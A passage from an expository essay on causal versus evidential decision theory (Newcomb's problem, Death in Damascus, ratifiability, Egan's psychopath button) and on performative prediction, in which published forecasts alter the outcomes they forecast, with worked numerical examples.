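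Even when exploration is safe, it shows the agent what follows from a *random* act, which may differ from what follows when she does the same thing deliberately. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant wants to work as a security guard. The interviewer judges character very well, or can read the applicant's code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if she could get away with it. An applicant who steals only when a rare random draw tells her to may still get the job, because the interviewer can't foresee the draw or doesn't hold a freak event against her. Her experience will then suggest that stealing benefits her. But if she steals habitually, interviewers will recognize this and turn her down.

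*Two Major Obstacles* gives a version of Newcomb's problem with the two bills. Besides the bill it takes, the agent gets a reward that is larger the more strongly a predictor expects it to take the $5. Suppose the agent picks a bill at random 2% of the time, and the reward is $100 multiplied by the predictor's probability that the agent will take the $5. The predictor knows only what the agent knows, so it can't foresee the random picks.

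| What the agent usually does | Reward from the prediction | Total when it takes the $5 | Total when it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 | $99 | $104 | $109 |
| Takes the $10 | $1 | $6 | $11 |

Whatever the agent's habit, taking the $10 pays $5 more in its experiments, because the prediction is the same whichever bill the random draw selects. So the agent learns to take the $10, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent usually gets $11 when it could usually have had $104.

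A causalist can reply that the experiments gave the right answer. A random draw works like the hospital's coin toss, so exploration estimates P(O | do(A)), and on any single occasion the agent gets $5 more by taking the $10. An evidentialist will say that exploration estimated the wrong quantity, since a deliberate choice of the $5 goes with a reward of $99 and a random one may not. But the causalist also has reason to be careful when the choice recurs, because the agent's habit today affects what the predictor will expect of it tomorrow, and the applicant's habit affects her next interview. Occasional random acts can't reveal these ordinary causal effects, because those acts leave the habit unchanged.

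## When deliberating changes the forecast

In Newcomb's problem, a causalist's opinion about what she will do raises or lowers the value she assigns to both acts, but taking both boxes stays $1,000 ahead. In some other problems, leaning towards an act is evidence that it is a bad choice, so whichever act she favours starts to look worse, and her estimate of what it would bring changes as she deliberates.

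### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper took the best-known example from a story that goes back at least to the ninth century, as Armendt notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks ahead from very reliable predictions. He will die if and only if the book names the city he is in.

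Suppose that survival is worth 10, that the trip to Aleppo costs 1, and that the predictions are perfect.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 9 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |

Let p be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. Since he is certain that the book is right, p is also his credence that Death will be in Aleppo. The causal expected utilities are:

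EU(go) = 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 10p

EU(stay) = 10p

If he is sure he will stay, going is worth 9 and staying is worth nothing. If he is sure he will go, going is worth −1 and staying is worth 10. So being sure of either act makes the other one better. If p is his probability of going, the two acts are equally good only when 9 − 10p = 10p, so p = 0.45 and both are worth 4.5. At that point he thinks Death is slightly more likely to be in Damascus than in Aleppo, which offsets the 1 unit of value he would lose by making the trip.

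An evidentialist avoids this trouble because the value he assigns to each act doesn't depend on p. Given that he goes, Death is in Aleppo and the result is −1, whereas given that he stays, Death is in Damascus and the result is 0. He therefore stays, which saves him the journey. Functional decision theory also recommends staying, for the same reason it recommends silence to the twin prisoners.

Staying seems sensible if nobody ever escapes. Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, similarly advises that someone who hears from an infallible oracle that a rabid dog will bite her should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, not poison the neighbours' dogs. The causalist's 4.5 is an average that includes outcomes the man knows will never happen, in which he and Death are in different cities. A causalist will reply, as she did about Newcomb's boxes, that the book is already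 written and one of the two cities really is safe. But in Newcomb's problem, unlike here, she knew which act was better.

### Ratifiability

Jeffrey proposed a test that asks how an act would look once you had chosen it. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best on the supposition that you have finally decided to perform it. In symbols, A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B:

U(A | you decide on A) ≥ U(B | you decide on A)

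The test gives these results when we use the causal formula, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time in Newcomb's problem:

| Suppose you have decided to | Value of doing so | Value of the other act | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 990,000 | 991,000 | No |
| Take both boxes | 11,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 10 | No |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 9 | No |

Jeffrey wanted evidential decision theory to recommend taking both boxes, and the test allowed this by separating the decision from the act. Once you have decided to take one box, you have all the evidence your choice can give you about the prediction, so taking the second box as well would tell you nothing more and would make you $1,000 richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that the test doesn't make the two theories agree in every case. Joyce has argued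 that the reasons for adopting the test rely on causal ideas, so an evidentialist who adopts it no longer has a purely evidential theory.

Some causalists, including William Harper, Paul Weirich and Sobel, required rational choices to be ratifiable. In the Damascus case, that rules out both of the man's options. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* asks how both can be wrong when he has no others.

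Harper's answer was to add the option of letting chance decide. Suppose the man has a device that sends him to Aleppo with 45% probability. Death can foresee the odds but not the result, and so also picks Aleppo with 45% probability. The man and Death then end up in different cities 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 49.5% of the time, and the man's expected utility is 10 × 0.495 − 0.45 = 4.5. Using the device is ratifiable, since both cities are worth 4.5 to someone who has decided to use it. He also does get an expected utility of 4.5 by using it, whereas he is certain to die if he simply chooses a city.

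The device helps only if Death can't foresee its result. In a version by Weirich, Death would know that the man was using such a method and would find him wherever he was. Armendt also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it, and the man in the original problem had no such device.

Requiring ratifiability can also give bad advice when a ratifiable act exists. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, discusses an example by Anil Gupta in which someone can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette or not smoke. People inclined to smoke one would do slightly better smoking the other, but terribly if they didn't smoke. People inclined not to smoke would do slightly worse if they smoked either. Not smoking is therefore the only ratifiable act, but someone who is nearly sure that she is inclined to smoke would be crazy to abstain for that reason.

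### Skyrms's model of deliberation

Brian Skyrms, whose causal formula averages over factors outside the decider's influence, treated deliberation as a process that takes time. In the model he published in 1990, which Joyce sets out in detail, the decider repeats these steps:

1. She works out the causal expected utility of each act from her present credences about the states.
2. She averages these values, weighting each by her credence that she will perform the act. Skyrms called the result the status quo.
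3. She raises her credence in acts that are worth more than the status quo and lowers her credence in acts that are worth less.
4. She adjusts her credences about the states to fit, and goes back to the first step.

She stops when another round would change nothing, at which point her credences are in *equilibrium*. The third step assumes that she thinks of herself as free to do whatever she judges best. When she discovers that an act looks better than she had realised, she has reason to expect to do it.

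Many rules would satisfy the third step. A simple one multiplies the credence in each act by the ratio of its expected utility to the status quo, on a scale where the worst outcome is worth zero. In Damascus the worst outcome is −1, so we add 1 to everything. Going is then worth 10(1 − p) and staying is worth 10p + 1, and the status quo is:

p · 10(1 − p) + (1 − p)(10p + 1) = (1 − p)(20p + 1)

The new credence in going is therefore:

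new p = p · 10(1 − p) / [(1 − p)(20p + 1)] = 10p / (20p + 1)

Suppose the man begins with only a 10% credence that he will go. On the original scale, his deliberation looks like this:

| Round | Credence in going | Value of going | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If he starts at 90% instead, he drops to 47% after one round and then to 45%. If he starts at zero, he never reaches 45%, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. He would remain certain that he will stay, even though he thinks going is worth 9. This is another reason to give every act a probability above zero.

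Where deliberation ends can depend on how fast the credences change. In an example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, you may take one of three boxes, and a very good predictor has filled two of them according to what she expected you to take:

| | She expected red | She expected green | She expected transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
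| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If you start by thinking the three predictions equally likely, red is worth about £103 and the others £100 each. Suppose you become certain at each stage that you will take whichever box looks best. Once you are sure you will take red, green looks best. Once you are sure of green, the transparent box looks best, and once you are sure of that, all three are worth £100 and you have no reason to change your mind. If you instead shift your credences gradually, always thinking each prediction as likely as the act it predicts, you approach a credence of two-thirds in taking red and one-third in taking green. At those credences, red and green are worth £110 each and the transparent box is still worth only £100.

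Joyce rules out the abrupt version by requiring that the decider not drop their credence in an act to zero just because the act is currently below average, since it may look better later. This restriction is reasonable, but it means the model needs some assumptions about how people change their minds as well as the principle that they should do what looks best.

### What to do at equilibrium

When the man reaches equilibrium at 45%, he still has to be in one city or the other. Theorists disagree about what the equilibrium implies he should do.

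Frank Arntzenius, who built on Skyrms's model in 2008, treats the equilibrium as a mixed act. As Armendt explains it, you perform the mixture just by acting while you are 45% confident that you will go and 55% confident that you will stay, so you need no coin or other device. This gives the man a ratifiable option, but it is peculiar because it consists in having certain beliefs, and he will still end up in a particular city. Joyce regards the equilibrium as an ordinary tie. The man may go, stay or toss a coin with any bias he likes, because these all have the same causal expected utility. On the strict view that only ratifiable acts are rational, a man who cannot act at random has no rational choice.

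Joyce's view is the simplest, but it doesn't explain the figure of 45%. If both acts are equally good, the man has no reason to choose Aleppo 45% of the time instead of 70% or never. If he knows that he always breaks ties by staying at home, he should expect to stay, and going becomes the better act again. So the tie lasts only while he can't tell how he will break it. Armendt notes that the connection between the equilibrium beliefs and the act that follows raises questions, but defers them.

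### The psychopath button

Egan argued that such cases refute causal decision theory. In his main example, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live with them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Let's say that pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he isn't a psychopath and −90 if he is, and that not pressing is worth 0. He believes that 91% of people who press are psychopaths, compared with 1% of people who don't. If s is his credence that he is a psychopath, then:

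EU(press) = 10(1 − s) − 90s = 10 − 100s

At first Paul thinks there is a 1% chance that he will press, which makes s about 2%. Pressing is then worth about 8, so causal decision theory seems to recommend it. But if he becomes sure that he will press, s rises to 91% and pressing is worth −81. An evidentialist values pressing at −81 from the start, so does not press.

Egan, who had been a causalist, argues that it is irrational to choose the option you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. He still thought that evidential decision theory was wrong about cases like the smoking lesion, so he rejected both causal and evidential decision theory and wrote that he wished he had another theory to offer. His paper also describes the Murder Lesion, a case in which Mary is thinking of shooting her rival Alfred and knows that a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Some people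 told Egan that they didn't find it clearly irrational for Mary to shoot, though nearly everyone agreed with him about the button.

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever argument Newcomb's problem already provides against causal decision theory. The cases are certainly similar. People who press the button nearly always do badly, as do people who take both boxes, and the causalist replies each time that the act didn't create the fact that made it turn out badly. However, someone who has decided to take both boxes still thinks it the better act, whereas Paul would change his mind as soon as he had decided to press. A causalist could therefore be unpersuaded by Newcomb's problem and still be troubled by the button case.

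### Waiting for the estimate to settle

Joyce replies that causal decision theory does not require anyone to press straight away. In effect, he compares Paul to a blackjack player who has one card face up and hasn't looked at the other. She can calculate from the visible cards that taking another card has the higher expected payoff, but it would be foolish to act on this when she could freely look at her hidden card first. Joyce concludes that you should act on your estimates only when they include all the freely available evidence about what your acts would cause.

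Joyce works through the Murder Lesion, but the same steps apply to the button. When Paul calculates that pressing is worth 8, he learns that he is a person to whom pressing looks like a good idea. This should make him more confident that he will press, and so more confident that he is a psychopath. He has to keep recalculating until doing so gives him no new evidence, because only then has he used all the evidence he has. With these numbers, he stops when he is 10% confident that he will press and 10% confident that he is a psychopath. Pressing is then worth 10 − 10 = 0, the same as not pressing. If his preferences had been no evidence about whether he was a psychopath, the value of pressing would have stayed at about 8, and Joyce would say that he should press, just as Paul would accept any other gamble on those terms.

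Arntzenius agrees that only the equilibrium estimates should guide Paul, but for a different reason. He holds that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. Whether Paul decides to press or not, he will immediately wish he had decided otherwise. Arntzenius considers this a defect in ordinary causal decision theory and adds a requirement that the decider be in equilibrium.

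Joyce thinks the theory needs no addition, and that foreseeable regret isn't a decisive objection to an act, because regret can be mistaken. Before he decides, Paul thinks there is a 10% chance that he is a psychopath, in which case he would be right to regret pressing, and a 90% chance that he isn't, in which case he would be right to regret *not* pressing. The loss from wrongly pressing is nine times the loss from wrongly holding back, so the two regrets balance.

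Joyce therefore permits Paul to press, and many people object even to that. Among 1,000 people in Paul's position, all at equilibrium, about 100 press. Of those, 91 are psychopaths, so the people who press lose 81 on average. The other 900 include only 9 psychopaths and would have gained 9 on average by pressing. The total is 100 × (−81) + 900 × 9 = 0, so zero is the correct average value of pressing across all 1,000 people, but 900 of them don't press. Joyce accepts this kind of consequence even when the correlation is nearly perfect. In the Murder Lesion, he says, people who shoot almost always miss, but people who don't shoot almost always pass up a golden opportunity.

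That position is consistent, and the 900 people would have been better off on the whole if they had pressed. But Paul knows that if he presses he will be one of the 100, and Joyce's reply requires him to ignore that until it is too late to matter. Joyce would say that Paul can't use this evidence yet, because he won't have it until he decides. Evidentialists think he can use it by supposing each act in turn, which is how their formula works.

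Joyce also distrusts the intuition that Paul or Mary should hold back, because psychologists have found that people weigh losses more heavily than gains and tend to favour the status quo. He tests this by redescribing the Murder Lesion so that Alfred is a tyrant on his way to murder ten innocent people. Not shooting is now worth −10 instead of 0, shooting and missing is worth −40 instead of −30, and shooting and hitting prevents the loss. The differences between the outcomes are unchanged, but Joyce finds that at least some people become less comfortable about doing nothing. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that considering risk aversion might make the button less embarrassing for causalists. These explanations may account for some of the reluctance, but Paul's doesn't look like a mere framing effect, because he expects that anyone who presses will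 probably die.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ahmed and the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation ought to settle on an option, not on a probability for each. Wedgwood's *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* accepts Egan's counterexamples and offers a new theory that accommodates them while staying as close as possible to causal decision theory. Ahmed instead argues that Egan's reasoning is flawed because it would make every option irrational in some other problems.

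Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, takes another route and argues that Egan's objection fails if what a decider chooses between are intentions.

Armendt defends causal decision theory without requiring an equilibrium. In his view, the theory endorses whatever is best by the decider's current beliefs, so its endorsement can change as those beliefs change. It endorses pressing while Paul thinks he is probably not a psychopath, and holding back once he confidently expects that pressing would kill him. Armendt says that Egan applies the endorsement that suited the earlier beliefs to the later ones. Egan's intuition also depends on stopping the deliberation at an arbitrary point, since one more step of the same reasoning would make Paul think he is safe after all.

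Armendt points out that deliberation always takes time that a person could spend on other things, and that calculating an equilibrium is hard when there are many options or the numbers are awkward. If continuing isn't worth the time and effort, it is rational to stop early and do what then looks best. Someone who can see that her deliberation will end in a tie can also skip the calculation and "just pick". This is good advice for choosing between two ordinary prizes, but it also means that Paul may rationally press if he has to act after his first calculation, and that what he should do depends on when someone interrupts him.

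### Comparing how far acts undermine themselves

A more recent proposal keeps the idea of ratifiability but makes it a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gallow in 2020 and David Barnett in 2022 suggested comparing how much better or worse each act looks than its rival once you suppose that you perform it. For two acts A and B, the score of A is:

U(A | A) − U(B | A)

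The rational choice is the act with the higher score.

| Problem | Score of one act | Score of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box: −1,000 | Both boxes: +1,000 |
| Death in Damascus | Go: −11 | Stay: −9 |
| Psychopath button | Press: −81 | Don't press: −9 |

The rule recommends taking both boxes, staying in Damascus and leaving the button alone, which are the answers many causalists would like to be able to give. It also gives the same answer however far deliberation has gone. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, says that orthodox causalists manage no news at all, because they ignore whatever performing an act would reveal. The rule's scores do take account of what an act reveals, but they use it to compare both acts in the same circumstances, whereas evidential decision theory compares pressing in a world where Paul is probably a psychopath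 with not pressing in a world where he probably isn't.

Jack Spencer objected in 2023 that the rule sometimes forbids an act the decider will perform, even though, given that she will perform it, the act has better prospects than any alternative. Suppose a predictor who is always right has put $1 in a red box if she expected you to take red, or $10 in a green box if she expected you to take green. Red has a score of 1 and green has a score of 10, so the rule recommends green. But if you are already sure that you will take red, you should also be sure that the green box is empty, and the rule still recommends green. Its defenders could answer that you shouldn't have been sure of taking red, but then the rule's recommendation would no longer be based on the beliefs you actually have.

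Two papers from 2024 suggest that any solution will conflict with other principles or choices that causalists favor. Gallow argues that a theory that removes instability must also reject the sure-thing principle, a form of dominance reasoning. Under this principle, someone who would prefer an act if a state held, and would also prefer it if the state didn't hold, should prefer it even without knowing whether the state holds. Rhys Borchert and Spencer argue that solutions to unstable problems are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A causalist who wants a firm reason not to press the button may therefore have to weaken the dominance argument that led her to causalism.

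## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The man in Damascus changed his forecast by thinking about it. A forecaster who advises someone else has a similar problem if that person acts on the forecast. Suppose the student still has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't, but her tutor tells her only her overall chance of passing. If the tutor says 90%, she will probably become complacent and not study, and her chance will fall far below 90%. A forecast of 20% would frighten her into studying, and she would probably pass.

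A *performative forecast* is one whose publication influences the outcome it is about. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, count such a forecast as correct if it equals the probability that results from publishing it. With F for the forecast and Y for the outcome:

F = P(Y | do(F))

Mathematicians call a number like this a *fixed point*. If the tutor gives it as the forecast, the student's chance of passing will be that same number.

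A forecast is self-defeating if making it causes it to be wrong, and self-fulfilling if making it causes it to be right. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a self-defeating example, in which a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, so drivers switch to it and congest it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a self-fulfilling one, in which a bank charges an applicant a higher interest rate because it predicts she will probably default, and the higher rate can push her into default.

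More than one forecast can be correct. A discouraged student might study only if her tutor puts her chance of success at 50% or more. If the tutor tells her 90%, she studies and has a 90% chance. If the tutor tells her 20%, she gives up and has a 20% chance. Both forecasts are correct, though she would be much better off hearing the first.

### When a correct forecast exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) answered this argument in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because nobody hears them, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction could come true even though people reacted to it. Herbert Simon asked the same question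 that year about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast.

Let R(F) be the probability that results from publishing the forecast F. On a graph of R(F) against F, the correct forecasts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal, R(F) = F. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at F = 0 and ends on or below it at F = 1. If the curve is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast would be correct if published. If the curve has a jump, it can miss the diagonal, and there may be no correct forecast to publish.

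Suppose the complacent student's probability of studying is 1 − F, so she is 10% likely to study if she hears 90%. Her chance of passing is then:

R(F) = 0.9(1 − F) + 0.2F = 0.9 − 0.7F

This is a straight line that falls from 90% at the left edge to 20% at the right. It crosses the diagonal where F = 0.9 − 0.7F, at about 53%. If the tutor tells her 53%, she is 47% likely to study and 53% likely to pass.

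Now suppose she reacts abruptly, and studies if and only if she hears a number below 50%. Her curve is flat at 90% for forecasts below 50%, then drops to 20% at 50% and stays there. It never meets the diagonal, so no forecast is correct.

| Forecast | Chance of passing, gradual reaction | Chance of passing, abrupt reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 90% |
| 40% | 62% | 90% |
| 53% | 53% | 20% |
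| 70% | 41% | 20% |
| 90% | 27% | 20% |

Institutions that use forecasts often react to them abruptly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response curve, including how far people will believe her. If the student only half trusts her tutor, the student's curve is different, and so is the correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, there may be no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow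 class of data.

Palacio-Vera's own model gives a more encouraging result for situations like traffic, in which people want to do the opposite of what they expect others to do. If enough people want this and revise their expectations after each mistake, a public forecast can be correct even when forecasters don't know how widely people believe them. In a bank run, by contrast, people want to do what everyone else does. A forecaster whom everyone believes can then correctly predict in public what she could not have predicted in private, because people learn from her forecast what to expect of each other.

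### Choosing the forecast at random

Perdomo shows that a forecaster can handle abrupt reactions to forecasts by randomising. Suppose the tutor has many students who react this way, and tells 42% of them that their chance of passing is 49% and the rest that it is 50%. The first group studies and 90% of them pass, while the second group doesn't study and 20% pass. The overall pass rate is 0.42 × 0.9 + 0.58 × 0.2, which is just under 50%, as is the average forecast.

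Forecasts are *calibrated* if events happen as often as predicted. For example, 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Perdomo uses a more demanding standard that also requires the forecasts to be right within many groups of people. He proves that a forecaster can always meet this standard by randomising, however people respond to the forecasts, and that existing algorithms can efficiently find such forecasts from data.

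An individual student cannot rely on such a forecast. Students who hear 49% pass 90% of the time, and those who hear 50% pass 20% of the time. The tutor's forecasts count as nearly calibrated only because tests for calibration have to treat 49% and 50% as almost the same forecast. Randomising thus answers Morgenstern's question about whether public forecasts can match events on average, but it does not give a student the forecast she needs to decide whether to study.

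### A forecast for each option

The tutor could have avoided this by giving the student two numbers, 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. These are correct however she reacts, since her reaction affects only whether she studies.

Boeken and colleagues make the same point with an epidemic for which no forecast is correct. A government imposes social distancing if and only if the forecast probability of many cases is above 1/2. In their simplified example, there will certainly be many cases without distancing and few with it. If the forecast is 1/2 or less, the government does nothing and many cases follow, so the forecast should have been 1. If the forecast is above 1/2, the government imposes distancing and few cases follow, so the forecast should have been 0.

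Now let the forecaster give one probability of many cases for each option, and let the government choose the option with the lower one. The correct conditional forecast is:

P(many cases | no distancing) = 1

P(many cases | distancing) = 0

One way to limit the problem is to forecast what will happen under a particular policy, for example that there will be few cases if the government imposes distancing. If the government then imposes distancing and few cases follow, the forecast was correct. Climate scientists similarly forecast global temperatures separately for several scenarios of future pollution. Another way is to forecast only a short time ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that covered such short periods that new public health measures would hardly have affected the results.

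The conditional forecast works because the option taken, A, screens off the forecast from the outcome:

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

Boeken and colleagues call this property *forecast-invariance*. Their Theorem 1 concerns someone who knows the causal diagram (which things influence which) but not the strength or form of the influences. It can be written as follows, where ⊥ means "is separated from" in the diagram:

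a correct forecast of Y given A exists in every model with this diagram ⇔ Y ⊥ F | A

A correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if any effect the forecast has on the outcome comes through the option taken.

One direction of the proof is easy. If the option separates the forecast from the outcome, P(Y | A) doesn't depend on what the forecaster publishes, so she can publish it. For the other direction, Boeken and colleagues suppose that another path connects the forecast to the outcome, and use it to construct a model in which whatever the forecaster publishes is wrong. They pick two different probabilities for the outcome. The outcome has the first probability unless the forecaster has published it for some option, in which case the outcome has the second.

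### When the forecast has another route to the outcome

A conditional forecast can also change the chance it predicts if the public reads it as well as the government. Suppose the government wants to impose a distancing rule but a court may block it. Without a rule, there is a 90% chance of many cases if people carry on as normal. But if they read that the chance without a rule is above 50%, enough of them stay at home to reduce it to 30%. A forecast of 90% for "no rule" therefore lowers the chance to 30%, while a forecast of 30% leaves it at 90%. The forecaster has the same problem with this half of her conditional forecast as with a single forecast.

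The theorem still allows her to forecast correctly in some cases. If people respond gradually, so that the chance without a rule is 0.9 − 0.6F, she can correctly forecast 56%. The argument from 1954 applies separately to each option. But she is no longer guaranteed a correct forecast, because she can't tell from the diagram alone whether people respond gradually or abruptly.

She could restore the guarantee by including the public's behaviour in the condition, with separate forecasts for cases such as "no rule, and people stay at home" and "no rule, and people carry on". These forecasts would be correct but harder to use, since the government controls the rule but not how people react to the news. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in lending. A bank could account for the effect of its interest rates on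 default by making a separate forecast for each rate. But customers who know that the bank uses a model may also change their payment patterns to get a better score, and conditioning on the interest rate does not account for that change.

Boeken and colleagues also assume that no hidden factor influences both the option and the outcome. Suppose the health minister has seen hospital reports that the forecaster hasn't. Her decision to impose distancing is much stronger evidence that the reports were bad if the forecast was mild than if it was grim. The probability of many cases given distancing would then depend on the forecast again, even if the public never read it. This is ordinary confounding, except that the forecast affects how much the minister's choice reveals.

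### Options that can't occur

In the epidemic example, the government always takes the option with the lower forecast, so nobody learns how many cases there would have been without distancing. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways a conditional forecast can be correct. It is *observationally correct* if it is right for every option a that has some chance of occurring once the forecast is published, P(A = a | do(F)) > 0. It is *counterfactually correct* if it is right for the options that then have no chance of occurring.

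The ratio P(Y and A) / P(A) is undefined for those options, so Boeken and colleagues use the causal probability P(Y | do(A, F)), which is the probability of outcome Y if someone published forecast F and brought about option A. The forecast can then be accurate or inaccurate, even though no one can check it by observation.

Errors in forecasts about options not taken can do harm. Suppose a government is choosing between distancing and masks, and the true chance of many cases is 30% with distancing and 10% with masks. The forecaster publishes 30% for distancing and 50% for masks, so the government chooses distancing. Over many epidemics, many cases follow 30% of the time, as forecast. Her forecast is observationally correct, but the government has taken the worse option and will never find out, because it never tries masks. Likewise, the agent that always took the $5 bill never found out that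 the $10 bill was the better choice.

The forecast affects which options can occur. If the forecaster had put masks at 20%, she would still have been wrong, but the government would have chosen masks and could have discovered the error. So the errors most likely to go undetected are those large enough to stop anyone from trying the option. A forecaster paid for accuracy may even have a reason to make such errors.

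### Stable and optimal forecasts

Forecasts now often come from machine-learning models, which developers fit to past data and refit as new data arrive. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and three colleagues began the study of performative prediction in machine learning and introduced two standards for a model whose use changes the data it predicts. Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that arise once people use the model, and Risk for the model's average error on a set of data.

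A model θₛ is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that θₛ produces:

Risk(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) for every θ

A model θₒ is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better on the data that the *other* model would produce:

Risk(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that a single forecast judged by such a rule is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. The tutor's 53% for the gradually complacent student is a fixed point, so it is stable.

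The tutor can find this number without knowing the response curve. Suppose she has a similar student each year and publishes the previous student's true chance of passing as her forecast. If she starts at 90%, her forecasts run 90%, 27%, 71%, 40%, 62%, 47% and so on, approaching 53%. Each miss is 70% as large as the one before, because a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by 0.7 points. If it moved the outcome by more than a point, the misses would grow. With the abrupt student, the forecasts would alternate between 90% and 20% forever. The 2020 paper proved more generally that repeated retraining leads to a unique stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure is well behaved.

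Stability is also easy to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer only needs to collect data while people are using the model and see whether another model would fit those data better. To check optimality, she would have to know what data she would get if people used each of the other models instead. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which nothing we hear challenges what we believe.

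Perdomo gives an example of how inaccurate a stable forecast can be. Suppose that publishing F makes the probability of an event F + 0.01 if F is at most 0.5, and F − 0.01 if F is higher. There is no fixed point, but a forecaster can be almost perfectly calibrated by randomising between 0.5 and a number just above it. The squared difference between her forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) then averages about 0.25, and no constant forecast does noticeably worse. If she published 0 instead, the event would happen only 1% of the time and her average error would be 0.01.

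By publishing 0, the forecaster makes the event easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning*, which means fitting the world as it currently is. An optimal model can use both. But a predictable outcome isn't necessarily a good one. For the discouraged student, a forecast of 90% has an average squared error of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a forecast of 20% has one of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the more accurate forecast is also the one that gets her to study. If her chance without studying were only 5%, though, a forecast of 5% would have an error of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the performatively optimal forecast would be the one that discourages her from studying and probably leads her to fail.

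Recent research has made stable models much easier to find. Earlier methods required the data to respond smoothly to the model, which ruled out decisions based on thresholds. Perdomo removed this requirement for forecasts that affect only the outcome, by showing that calibrated random forecasts are stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the idea to any learning algorithm whose average performance over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The result is a stable *mixture*, in which an institution switches at random between several models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows how to find such mixtures with exponentially fewer deployments, which matters because putting a new model into use often costs far more than collecting data. These methods make stable mixtures easier to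 find, but no more likely to be good ones to use.

When a model's predictions affect people, it can be harder to learn about those people from the data. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose predictions influence both its existing users and the wider population it might reach. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicts while everyone else does the opposite, so the data from existing users make the app look more accurate than it is. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how wrong a model can be in such cases, and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

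Conditional forecasts can be both stable and optimal. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the target is forecast-invariant and every option always has some chance of occurring, the developer needs to fit the conditional forecast only once, because P(Y | A) stays the same whatever she publishes. They measure optimality by the distance between the forecast and the true probability, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering towards outcomes that are easy to predict. The proof also assumes that the developer's model is flexible enough to represent the truth.

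### Accurate forecasts that lead to harm

Doctors often use a patient's predicted outcome to decide on treatment, and medical researchers usually judge the prediction model by its accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) explains how this can go wrong. In its main example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients with the best chance of surviving six months. The centre's researchers use past records to build a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour was growing.

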